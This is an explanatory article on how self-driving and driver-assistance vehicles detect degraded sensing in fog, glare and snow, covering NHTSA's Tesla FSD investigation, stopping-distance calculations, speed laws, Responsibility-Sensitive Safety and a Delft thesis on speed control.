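The landmark test depends on the vehicle knowing where it is, which is also harder in fog. Patel and colleagues cite a proposal for dealing with this, in which the vehicle recognises low visibility and adjusts how much its position estimate depends on each sensor reading. The proposal uses a three-sigma criterion, a common rule that treats a reading as suspect if it differs from the expected value by more than three times the typical error. If errors are normally distributed, about one reading in 370 differs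 by that much by chance.

None of these methods can warn a vehicle about fog it hasn't reached. Weather data from outside sources can, but it often describes conditions somewhere other than the road. Waymo points out that weather stations are typically at airports. One station near San Francisco Bay stands on a mountain at 1,083 metres, above most of the area's clouds, which lie at roughly 460 to 760 metres. Weather radar doesn't directly measure conditions near the ground, and Waymo's cars have detected drizzle that the local radar missed.

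Waymo therefore combines its cars' readings into a fog map, which tracks the fog as it comes in from the Pacific and burns off later in the morning. The map can be out of date on streets where no car has taken a recent reading, because fog drifting at 5 metres per second moves 4.5 kilometres in 15 minutes.

### When sensors or models disagree

A vehicle can also use other traffic to test its sensors. If radar is following a car 90 metres ahead and the camera loses it, although the camera can normally detect cars at that distance, the camera is probably degraded. This test needs no map, but it doesn't work on an empty road. In fog, a camera and a lidar may lose the same car at about the same time, so comparing them may not reveal the problem. A vehicle that has only cameras can compare their overlapping views, which may reveal one dirty lens but not fog in front of them all.

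Such a car can still run several detectors on the same picture. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested this at NIST, the US standards institute, in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They ran five detectors on pictures from a driving simulator in which a car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h. They counted the approach as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres, and then stayed at least that high. They measured disagreement between the detectors by the standard deviation of the five confidence scores.

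The researchers began with 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of sign obstruction. Fog density and the height of the sun mattered most among the weather factors. The scores varied most in the thickest fog with the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. It is dark when the sun is that low, so this result is evidence about fog at night, not about glare. The simulator sets fog as a percentage, which can't be converted into a visual range.

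The detectors did disagree widely when detection was unreliable. In one run, at night and in rain, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The detectors' average confidence rose to 0.68 at about 17 metres, fell to 0.55 at 14 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres, which is half the stopping distance. They disagreed strongly over most of the approach. However, the ambulance probably caused most of the delay. With the same obstruction in clear daylight, the average reached 0.75 only about a metre earlier.

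Disagreement between detectors cannot reveal an object that all of them miss. If three detectors give a sign a score of 0.9 and two give it 0, the standard deviation is 0.44, which is a clear warning. If all five give it 0, the standard deviation is 0, the same as on an empty road. In the run with the ambulance at night, average confidence was still close to zero at the stopping distance, where the car most needed a warning. In another run, in clear weather, Vassilev and colleagues altered the sign's colour, texture and contrast, and at one point average confidence dropped to about 0.15 while disagreement shrank.

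All five detectors were trained on the same collection of photographs, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Detectors trained on different photographs might share fewer mistakes, but they would all still depend on the light that reached the camera.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public account of vehicles failing to detect on the road that their sensing was degraded comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras were degraded.

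On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) after identifying four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. By 18 March 2026, when the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), it had identified nine crashes, which together killed one person and injured another.

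NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the preliminary stage of the agency's investigation. It reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

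The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the degradation software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, if the cars had had the update, it might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the agency thinks there may be more of them.

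The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. When NHTSA opened it, the agency extended its concern to the updated software and added six recent incidents for review.

Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software works from the amount of light each pixel records, before the usual processing turns it into a picture. That could preserve faint differences that processing discards. It couldn't recover detail from a pixel that has already reached its maximum reading, or contrast that fog has removed before the light reaches the lens. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla which cars had the feature and what tests had shown.

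NHTSA made that request in its letter of 2 July. It also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. The agency asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. It also questioned Tesla's publicity, including Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in.

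Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. No finding or recall appears to have followed by early December. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese motoring column that discloses it was written with AI, still treated the investigation as open on 5 December. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

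The nine crashes are good evidence that the warnings can fail in ordinary glare, fog and dust, but they don't show how often. The investigation started from crashes, so it doesn't count the times FSD gave a warning and the driver took over in time. The crashes also don't prove that radar would have prevented the collisions, but a radar still tracking the car ahead would have provided evidence that the cameras were no longer detecting it.

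A driver can't necessarily check the cameras by looking at the car's display. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes how FSD version 15, which reached its first users in November 2026, recreates the surrounding street on screen in real time. If the software misses a stopped lorry, the screen would presumably show an empty lane.

### False alarms and late alarms

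Engineers can make any of these methods raise the alarm sooner by lowering its threshold, but it will then also raise more false alarms. Suppose a lens check runs ten times a second and wrongly reports a problem 1% of the time. Acting on every report would cause a false alarm about every ten seconds. If the errors are independent, requiring three reports in a row would cut that to about one every 28 hours. Waiting for the two extra reports would take 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels less than 6 metres.

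Real errors are rarely independent. The bright exit of a tunnel might saturate a camera for two seconds and produce 20 reports in a row. To ignore tunnel exits, the software would have to wait longer than two seconds, which would make it equally slow to respond to fog. If a car entered a fog bank at 100 km/h and a lorry had stopped 100 metres inside, a two-second wait plus a driver's reaction time of a second and a half would leave the car 3 metres from the lorry when it began to brake.

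False alarms are a problem even for an accurate detector, because good visibility is so much more common than bad. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of the minutes in which the cameras are degraded and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. If the cameras are degraded in 0.5% of all minutes, about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. Drivers who keep getting false alarms may learn to ignore them. Weather data from outside the vehicle can help. On a morning when the chance of degraded cameras is 20%, based on the forecast, about 96% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

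Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert may reflect this problem. In 2024 the company changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which would make false alarms less annoying but real ones easier to miss. Tesla's reasons are not public, and NHTSA has asked for them. The agency also requested the thresholds Tesla uses and counts of correct, false and missed detections, and asked whether efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility had led the system to miss more real problems. Those figures, together with the delay between fog or glare first coming into view and the alert appearing, would show how Tesla had balanced false alarms against missed detections.

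A driverless vehicle has no driver to warn, so it has to change how it drives when it detects that its sensors may be degraded. It can match its response to the strength of the evidence, and begin to slow on evidence far too weak to justify stopping. If a needless response does harm F and a failure to respond does harm M, the vehicle should respond once the probability that its sensors are degraded exceeds F/(F + M). Suppose a failure to respond does 100 units of harm. If slowing a little for no reason does 1 unit, the vehicle should slow at a probability of about 1%. If stopping on the shoulder for no reason does 50 units, it should stop only above about 33%.

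Some driver assistance systems already reduce speed in this way. *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* (2025), from the Tesla fan site Tesla Oracle, describes a drive in a heavy downpour. Instead of showing the usual "FSD degraded" message, the system limited the car's top speed and displayed "Maximum speed limited – Poor road conditions detected". The account doesn't give the visibility or the distance at which the cameras could still detect a stopped car, so readers can't tell whether the limit was low enough.

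## The speed from which a vehicle can stop within what it sees

A speed cap for bad weather is low enough if a vehicle travelling at the cap can stop before it reaches an obstacle that has just come within its detection range. The highest such speed depends on the detection range, the reaction time and the coefficient of friction between the tires and the road.

A vehicle moving at v metres per second covers v·t metres during a reaction time of t seconds. Friction can then slow it by at most µg every second, where µ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Stopping takes v/(µg) seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2µg). At the highest safe speed, the whole stopping distance equals the detection range, D:

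v·t + v²/(2µg) = D

Solving this for v gives

v = √((µgt)² + 2µgD) − µgt

Suppose the detection range is 50 metres. On dry asphalt, with µ at 0.7, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can travel at 64 km/h at most and still stop in time, and a machine that reacts in half a second can travel at 83. On packed snow, with µ at 0.2, the limits are 41 and 47 km/h. Reacting a second sooner therefore raises the maximum speed by nearly 19 km/h on dry asphalt but only 6 on snow, where braking takes up most of the distance. Even with no reaction time, a vehicle could travel at only 50 km/h on this snow.

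The table gives the highest safe speeds in km/h, first for a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and then for half a second.

| Detection range | Dry asphalt (µ = 0.7) | Wet road (µ = 0.4) | Packed snow (µ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 39 / 55 | 34 / 44 | 27 / 32 |
| 50 m | 64 / 83 | 53 / 65 | 41 / 47 |
| 100 m | 101 / 122 | 82 / 94 | 62 / 68 |
| 200 m | 155 / 177 | 123 / 136 | 91 / 97 |

A quick reaction can make up for a shorter detection range. At 64 km/h a vehicle covers 18 metres in a second, so if a machine reacts a second sooner than a driver, it needs 18 metres less range at that speed. If a driver can see a pedestrian at 50 metres and the machine can detect the same pedestrian only at 32, both can safely drive at 64 km/h on dry asphalt.

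### Realistic reaction times

Both reaction times are assumptions. For an alert driver, 1.5 seconds is a common figure, but American road designers allow 2.5 seconds, as McCann and Fontaine did in Virginia. A driver who can see 50 metres and takes 2.5 seconds to react has to keep to 51 km/h on dry asphalt and 36 km/h on packed snow. Fog can also slow reactions, by about a quarter of a second in the simulator study by Caro and colleagues.

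A machine's half-second reaction time has to cover recording the scene, detecting the obstacle, deciding to brake and building pressure in the brakes. Waiting for three detections in a row at ten frames a second takes 0.2 seconds. That leaves 0.3 seconds for everything else, which is feasible but tight.

In fog, an obstacle's confidence score may hover around the detection threshold, so getting three detections in a row can take much longer than in clear air. If this raises the reaction time to one second, the safe speed on dry asphalt falls from 83 to 73 km/h. Engineers therefore need to measure both the detection range and the reaction time in fog.

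### Friction on snow and ice

Guo (2025), in *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, takes typical friction coefficients from earlier research: 0.60 for dry roads, 0.40 in rain, 0.28 on snow and 0.18 on ice. These are rough guides, because grip also depends on temperature, snow depth, dirt on the road and tyre condition. The coefficient for ice close to its melting point can be far below 0.18. At a coefficient of 0.1, a driver travelling at 41 km/h, the safe speed on packed snow when the driver can see 50 metres ahead, needs about 83 metres to stop.

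A vehicle can't easily measure how much grip it has, because the limit becomes apparent only when the tyres begin to slip. Braking gently at 1 metre per second squared without slipping shows only that the coefficient of friction, µ, is at least 0.1. Braking hard would give a better estimate but could cause a skid or surprise the driver behind. Between such tests the vehicle has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the air temperature, the look of the road and reports from vehicles ahead.

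Overestimating friction can cause a collision. Suppose a vehicle with a range of 50 metres and a reaction time of half a second drives at 55 km/h, a speed based on the snow value of µ, 0.28. If the surface is ice, with µ at 0.18, the vehicle needs 74 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle at the edge of its range while still travelling at about 33 km/h.

Driving downhill lengthens the braking distance, especially on slippery roads, because gravity works against the brakes. A 5-degree descent has the same effect as lowering the friction coefficient µ by 0.087. This lengthens the braking distance by about 15% on dry asphalt but by 78% on packed snow. In Guo's simulations, the highest safe speed was 20 to 25 km/h lower on a 5-degree descent than on a 5-degree climb.

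### Speed rules for human drivers

Many American courts already require drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, a doctrine lawyers call "assured clear distance ahead". Several states, including Ohio, Michigan and Pennsylvania, have written it into their statutes. Courts differ over exceptions for sudden emergencies, such as an obstacle that enters the clear stretch without warning.

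The doctrine is a specific case of the basic speed rule, which requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, whatever the posted limit. Texas normally sets posted limits for good weather and dry pavement, although it can add a separate limit for wet weather, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Weather and Visibility*. An automated driving system that only obeyed the posted limit could therefore break the basic speed rule in fog or snow.

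Germany's road traffic order, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), requires drivers always to be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see, or within half of it on roads so narrow that they might endanger oncoming vehicles. When fog, snowfall or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres, drivers may not exceed 50 km/h and must go slower if conditions require it.

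The distance is halved because both vehicles need room to stop. If two drivers on a single-track road first see each other at 50 metres, each has only 25 metres to stop. On dry asphalt, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, this cuts the safe speed from 64 to 39 km/h. A self-driving vehicle that reacts faster still has to allow for an oncoming human driver, who may use more than half the distance.

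Article 81 of the regulation that implements China's road traffic safety law caps expressway speeds at 60 km/h when visibility is below 200 metres, 40 km/h below 100 metres and 20 km/h below 50 metres. Below 50 metres, drivers must also leave the expressway at the nearest exit. The table compares the German and Chinese caps with the stopping distances of a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds.

| Visibility | Highest permitted speed | Stopping distance on dry asphalt | Stopping distance on packed snow |
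|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 m (China) | 60 km/h | 45 m | 96 m |
| Under 100 m (China) | 40 km/h | 26 m | 48 m |
| Under 50 m (China) | 20 km/h | 11 m | 16 m |
| Under 50 m (Germany) | 50 km/h | 35 m | 70 m |

The two higher Chinese speed caps are low enough for packed snow. A driver at 60 km/h can stop in 96 metres, and a lower cap applies once visibility falls to 100 metres. The German limit of 50 km/h is safe at a visibility of 50 metres only on a road with reasonable grip, and at 30 metres it is too fast even on dry asphalt. When grip is poor or visibility is that short, the general duty to stop within the visible distance requires a lower speed, so a vehicle programmed only with the 50 km/h limit could drive too fast.

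Chinese authorities also impose temporary limits over whole areas. The news report *大雾影响,上海全市高速限速60公里,G40、G1503部分路段临时封闭* (陈, 2026) describes a foggy January morning in Shanghai, when forecasters expected visibility below 500 metres in the eastern districts and below 200 metres in places. Police limited expressway speeds to 40 km/h in two eastern districts and 60 km/h in the rest of the city, and closed some sections. Where visibility was still several hundred metres, these limits were much lower than the stopping calculation requires, but they protected drivers who might run into thicker fog.

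Most methods for setting speed limits in bad weather still relied on broad categories rather than calculation, according to *Speed limit model of expressway in rain and fog* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2021). A calculation for one vehicle also leaves out how drivers respond to each other. *雾天高速公路车辆跟驰安全分析与控制策略* (秦, 肖 and colleagues, 2025) simulated lines of cars in fog. In thick fog, the risk of rear-end crashes was lowest with a limit of 60 km/h and highest with 100. In light fog, it was lowest at 40 and 80 and highest at 60. This uneven pattern may come partly from the simulation's model of how drivers follow each other, but it is a reason to test a limit on a whole line of traffic before assuming that a lower one is safer.

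### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, translated a driver's legal duty of care into formulas that software can check. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines the smallest safe gap between two vehicles and requires the one behind to brake when the gap becomes smaller. If we leave out any acceleration during the reaction time, which the full formula allows for, the gap is

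v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and b is how hard it can be relied on to brake. u is the speed of the car ahead and B is the hardest braking to expect from it. If the car ahead is stationary, u is zero and the gap equals the ordinary stopping distance.

A vehicle needs a much smaller gap behind a moving car than behind a stationary one, because the moving car also takes some distance to stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 80 km/h. The one behind reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the one ahead might brake at 8. The formula gives a gap of 21 metres, compared with 52 metres for a stationary car. A vehicle with a detection range of 30 metres could therefore follow another car at 80 km/h but could not stop in time for a parked one.

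Differences in grip matter more on snow. If two cars are travelling at 50 km/h and can brake equally well, the one behind needs a gap of 7 metres to allow for the same half-second reaction. If the car ahead has better tyres and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, while the one behind can brake at only 2, it needs a gap of 23 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values. They note that the values can differ between robotic and human drivers, and between wet, icy and snowy roads. Assuming very hard braking by the car ahead makes the model safer but the driving more timid. If this assumed braking, B, were infinite, a vehicle would have to treat every car in front as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible.

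### Driving towards what the sensors can't detect

One of the five rules behind RSS is to be careful where visibility is limited. A vehicle must assume that any hidden position might contain another road user moving at any speed, unless that assumption would be unreasonable. Without this exception, a car could never pull out from behind a building, because the building might always hide another car approaching at an enormous speed.

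The rule was written for situations where buildings, parked vehicles or other solid obstructions block the view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention limited sensor range, but their formal definition treats an object as visible once nothing blocks the straight line to it. Fog isn't a solid obstruction, so an object in fog can count as visible even when the sensors can't detect it. To apply the rule in fog, engineers have to treat everything beyond the detection range as hidden.

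The safe speed then depends on which hidden dangers count as unreasonable. RSS allows both lower and upper limits on the speed a vehicle may assume for hidden traffic. If a regulator set the lower limit for motorways above zero, a vehicle could assume that no lorry had stopped in the fog ahead. If the lower limit stayed at zero, the stopping-distance rule would apply again.

RSS also allows a vehicle to assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary one. To stop in time, a car following at 108 km/h and braking at 10 metres per second squared would need a gap of 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, plus the distance it travels during its reaction time. They reject this gap as a general requirement because motorway drivers commonly follow more closely.

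That compromise is reasonable in clear weather but doubtful in fog, when many drivers follow too closely, as they did on the M4. If the car ahead hits something and stops almost instantly, a vehicle that relied on the assumption would become part of a pile-up, even though it might not be at fault under RSS.

A more cautious way to plan in fog is to end every planned path with a stop within the stretch of road that the sensors have confirmed is clear. The software might make a new plan ten times a second. Each time the sensors confirm more clear road, the software moves the planned stop farther ahead, so the passengers never notice it. If the sensors don't confirm any more clear road, the vehicle carries out the stop it has already planned.

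This method also slows a vehicle before it enters a fog bank, if the vehicle can recognise the bank from outside. Suppose the detection range inside is 50 metres and the road is dry. A vehicle that reacts in half a second must then enter at no more than 83 km/h. If it is travelling at 100 km/h and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it must start braking about 60 metres before the edge. If it entered at 100 km/h and detected a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead, it would still be travelling at about 60 km/h when it hit the lorry.

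Mathematicians can prove that vehicles following the RSS rules will not collide, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) does this for cars travelling one behind the other, using software that checks each step of the proof. But the proof doesn't cover a lorry that the sensors miss. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vehicle can't be sure of keeping the rule against hitting someone from behind if it doesn't detect the vehicle ahead. One attempt to deal with this is PURSS, an extension of RSS cited in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), which aims to account for uncertain perception.

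### Choosing a detection range from uncertain detections

The formula for speed requires a single detection range, but a detector may find a car at 70 metres one time and at 40 another time. Guo measured this variation for cameras in the CARLA driving simulator. Guo placed a red saloon car at 5-metre steps up to 120 metres away, in fog, in rain and on wet roads, by day, under cloud and at night. Guo then recorded the farthest step at which the software detected the car without having missed it at any closer step.

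In the thesis, Guo trained a detector on simulated bad weather and compared it with a general-purpose one. The training set included 45,000 pictures from six virtual towns. Guo then tested the specially trained detector in those towns and in three that were not in the training set. The table shows average detection distances at two confidence thresholds.

| Detector and test location | Threshold 25% | Threshold 50% |
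|---|---|---|
| Trained on bad weather, familiar towns | 65 m | 60 m |
| Trained on bad weather, new towns | 54 m | 51 m |
| General-purpose, the six familiar towns | 42 m | 36 m |

Training on bad weather mattered more than lowering the threshold, which added only a few metres and led to a false-alarm rate of 3.8% in the new towns. Rain and wet roads at night caused the shortest detection distances, roughly 20 to 40 metres depending on the detector.

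The average detection distance is too optimistic a basis for choosing a speed, because the detector does worse than that about half the time. In the new towns, at the lower threshold, the variance was about 200 square metres, a standard deviation of about 14 metres. If the distances are normally distributed, as Guo assumes, the detector's range exceeds 54 metres half the time and 21 metres 99% of the time. For a self-driving vehicle that reacts in half a second on dry asphalt, the safe speed is 86 km/h with a range of 54 metres and 50 km/h with a range of 21 metres.

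The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the vehicle meets an obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal crash per million hours of driving and propose a target a thousand times lower. Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle meets a stationary obstacle in fog once every 10,000 hours. If it missed one obstacle in a hundred, and every such crash were fatal, those crashes alone would equal the human rate. To meet the target, it could miss no more than one in 100,000. A normal curve fitted to a few test runs can't establish a rate that low, because rare failures often have causes that the tests didn't include.

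Missing an object matters more if the vehicle might hit it, so Volk and colleagues propose a score for perception software that gives such misses extra weight. To calculate it, they predict where everything will be during the time the vehicle needs to brake to a stop in the present weather, plus 10%. At 50 km/h, that is about 2.2 seconds if the vehicle can brake at 7 metres per second squared, but 7.6 seconds if it can manage only 2. A missed car that would be irrelevant on a dry road may therefore lower the score on snow. A miss that would probably kill someone reduces the score to zero.

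### The Delft speed controller

Guo next calculated how fast a car could go and still stop within detection distances of 34 to 69 metres, which varied with the weather and with whether the town was new to the detector. Guo measured braking distances in a physics simulator at speeds from 1 to 120 km/h, at four levels of friction and on slopes of up to 5 degrees. Cars could generally travel 5 to 15 km/h faster in familiar towns than in new ones.

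These speeds are somewhat too high, because the simulated brakes worked instantly and the calculation included no reaction time. The formula above gives a car with a detection range of 57 metres and a µ of 0.6 a maximum speed of 93 km/h if it brakes instantly, but only 83 km/h if braking is delayed by half a second.

Guo then trained a controller by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. At each step, the controller received the car's speed, the slope, the friction coefficient, the detection distance, the braking distance and the gap to the car ahead. It could accelerate or brake. It lost points for straying from the calculated safe speed, for needing more distance to stop than it could see, for abrupt changes and, most of all, for collisions.

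No collisions occurred in the tests. The controller drove more slowly than the calculated maximum, but faster on average than one that did not have the braking distance. This advantage was clearest on dry roads and negligible on ice. In a separate test on a flat road, a controller that used the simulated braking distances reached higher speeds than one that used the formula v²/(2µg), again mostly on dry roads.

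The thesis shows that a controller can learn to balance speed against stopping distance, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is estimating detection distance and friction on a real vehicle. The controller looked up its detection distance in a table for the current weather, with some random variation, and received the friction coefficient directly. A vehicle that already knew both could use the formula at the start of this section to get a reasonable speed without any training.

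Other limits make the exact figures unreliable. CARLA can't simulate falling snow, so Guo used detection distances from rain and wet roads for snow and ice. The controller trained on a single map, followed one car in one lane and encountered no pedestrians. The detection tests used a red car because it stands out. Light fog seemed to help the specially trained detector slightly, which Guo suspects may be a quirk of the simulator. The general-purpose detector did worse in fog, as physics would suggest.

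### Tesla's speed cap

Tesla's cars already lower their top speed when visibility is poor. Cappo, in *Tesla Autopilot Will Now Limit Top Speed When Driving Through Inclement Weather*, describes a photograph of a car's screen showing the message "autopilot speed limited due to poor visibility" and a maximum speed of 75 mph (121 km/h). Cappo considers that speed too fast for very wet or snowy roads.

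Stopping distances support that judgement. From 121 km/h, a vehicle that reacts in half a second needs about 99 metres to stop on dry asphalt, 160 on a wet road and 303 on packed snow. A cap that high could be adequate in thin fog on a dry motorway, but not in fog with a visual range of 100 metres, where a camera loses sight of even a black object at about that distance.

By 2025, Tesla Oracle reported, the message had changed to mention only "poor road conditions", which could mean poor grip, poor visibility or both. Neither account gives any detection range or friction coefficient used to set the cap, so it isn't clear whether Tesla calculates a stopping distance or applies a fixed limit for each kind of weather.

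Because these are driver-assistance systems, the cap should also allow for the driver. Cappo makes the same point, noting that the driver might have to take over at any time. If the software misses a stationary car, the driver has to see it and brake, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds or more. Stopping from 121 km/h on a wet road would then take at least 194 metres.

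## Whether to match human drivers, the sensors or the traffic

A driverless vehicle isn't limited by human eyesight in fog, but the people around it are. Suppose its radar detects obstacles at 200 metres on a wet motorway where people can see only 60. By the stopping-distance formula, a human driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds should go no faster than 60 km/h. The vehicle reacts in half a second and could stop in time from 136 km/h, so it could travel at the speed limit, say 105 km/h. The other drivers will probably be doing about 82 km/h, the average that McCann and Fontaine recorded on Interstate 77 in similarly thick fog.

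### The case for each speed

The law favours the speed of a careful human driver. The US rule for lorries and other commercial vehicles, eCFR's *Hazardous conditions; extreme caution*, requires drivers to slow down when fog, snow or similar conditions impair visibility or traction. It makes no exception for a lorry with radar, though it doesn't specify how much drivers must slow down. German federal law is more mixed. It requires drivers to adapt their speed to their own abilities and the vehicle's characteristics, which could allow a vehicle with good radar to go faster, but its 50 km/h cap for very thick fog applies whatever the vehicle can detect.

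Passengers, police and courts can also check a speed based on human sight, because they know roughly how far they can see. They can't judge from how far away a radar can distinguish a stopped lorry from a bridge. Waymo advertises radar that detects objects through fog, yet its cars follow the National Weather Service's advice for human drivers.

On the second view, human eyesight is irrelevant because it doesn't affect whether an automated vehicle can stop. Waymo (2019) called visibility one of the greatest limits on drivers' performance and argued that automated vehicles could reduce that limit. If they can, making them drive as though they had human eyes wastes time and gives companies less reason to fit better sensors. Kodiak's *Taking self-driving trucks to new dimensions with 4D radar* describes long-range radar as critical to running its lorries around the clock.

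The same principle sometimes requires a vehicle to go slower than people do. By the earlier formulas, a lidar with a range of 200 metres in clear air would detect a dark surface at about 23 metres in fog with a visual range of 60 metres. A vehicle that relied on it could drive at no more than 42 km/h on the wet motorway, compared with 60 km/h for a careful human driver.

Andreas Wendel, Kodiak's chief technology officer, gives the third answer in CCJ's *AV developers integrate weather for safety, rerouting*. Kodiak's lorries slow down in fog even though their radar works through it, because "we don't want anyone else to be surprised". Wendel argues that when other drivers can't see well, "you don't want to be the fastest vehicle on the road suddenly", even if you can see all of them.

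In a 1992 ruling, Germany's Federal Court of Justice used similar reasoning about fast driving in general. According to *Angepasste Geschwindigkeit*, a safety leaflet from the German accident insurer BGN, the court found that drivers who exceed 130 km/h, the recommended maximum on motorways, add to the danger because other people don't expect such speeds and tend to underestimate them. These drivers may have to pay part of the damage even if they did not cause the crash.

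Wendel's argument is a reason not to drive faster than the traffic, but it doesn't justify keeping up with traffic that is going too fast to stop in time. For that, someone would have to show that driving slower than the traffic is dangerous enough to justify the extra speed.

### What pedestrians and following drivers can't see

If fog made approaching cars look slower, pedestrians might step out in front of them. *The effect of contrast on pedestrians' perception of vehicle speed* (Sudkamp and Souto, 2023) tested whether cars do look slower, using videos of a white car approaching a zebra crossing. In each trial, people watched a clear view of the car at 50 km/h and a second view at another speed, then picked the faster car. The table shows how fast the car in the second view had to go to seem as fast as the first, averaged over the 80 people whose answers were consistent enough to use.

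| Second view | Speed that seemed equal (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Clear | 49.3 |
| Contrast reduced equally everywhere | 53.5 |
| Fog, visual range about 150 m | 46.5 |
| Fog, visual range about 60 m | 48.0 |

Cars therefore looked slightly faster in realistic fog and slower when contrast fell equally everywhere. Pretto and colleagues found the same pattern when drivers judged their own speed. In the thicker fog, though, the difference from the clear view was small enough to be chance. A second experiment, with 31 students in a supervised computer room, repeated the result for the thinner fog. Adding trees or road markings didn't remove the effect.

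Sudkamp and Souto suggest that people judge a car's speed mostly by the last part of its approach, when it emerges from the fog and its image moves fastest across the eye. They did not test whether people would cross the road. Objects in fog also tend to look farther away, so people might still judge the arrival time of a car that seems faster about right. The experiments give little reason to worry that pedestrians underestimate speed in fog, although people with cataracts may well underestimate it, because cataracts lower contrast at every distance.

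The greater danger is that pedestrians don't see the vehicle at all. Suppose someone gets out of a broken-down car, sees 60 metres of empty road and steps into the lane. A self-driving vehicle just beyond that distance, travelling at 105 km/h, would need 123 metres to stop on the wet road. Its 200-metre radar range wouldn't help, because the lane was still empty when the vehicle was 200 metres away. To stop within 60 metres, it could go no faster than 71 km/h. It could drive faster only if it could detect people beside the road early enough to slow down before they stepped out.

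Drivers behind the vehicle may not see why it is braking, but long-range radar can help them by letting the vehicle brake early and gently. If the vehicle slows at 1 metre per second squared, a follower who takes 1.5 seconds to react loses about a metre of the gap before braking. If it slows at 6 metres per second squared, which would take more grip than this wet road offers, the follower loses nearly 7 metres and is closing at 32 km/h.

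A longer gap to the car in front also gives the vehicle more room to slow gently. In *A Comprehensive Investigation of Visibility Problems on Highways*, Abdel-Aty found that drivers in Florida had less time before a possible collision as visibility fell. The average gap between vehicles affected this time more than average speed did.

A fast self-driving vehicle might also lead other people to drive too fast. In the simulator study *Car Following Decisions Under Three Visibility Conditions and Two Speeds*, drivers in fog at 80 km/h split into two groups, and one group stayed close enough to see the car ahead, even though official advice is to leave a longer gap. If drivers like these followed the lights of a self-driving lorry at 105 km/h, they would be matching a speed that relies on the lorry's radar, without having radar themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this on the road, but it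 strengthens Wendel's argument.

### The danger of being slower than the traffic

At 1:50 one morning in January 1995, a vehicle entered dense fog on Interstate 40 near Menifee, Arkansas, and slowed from 105 km/h to about 60. Another vehicle hit it from behind, and more drivers then ran into the wreckage at 24 to 97 km/h. The crash involved eight articulated lorries and a van, and killed five people. *Multiple Vehicle Collision with Fire during Fog near Milepost 118*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, attributes the crash to the speed at which many of the drivers entered the fog. Even if the faster drivers are at fault, a self-driving vehicle that slows in fog still has to avoid being hit by them.

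Crashes in fog are often rear-end collisions. On Interstate 77, McCann and Fontaine classed 64% of low-visibility crashes as rear-end, compared with 25% of crashes in clear conditions.

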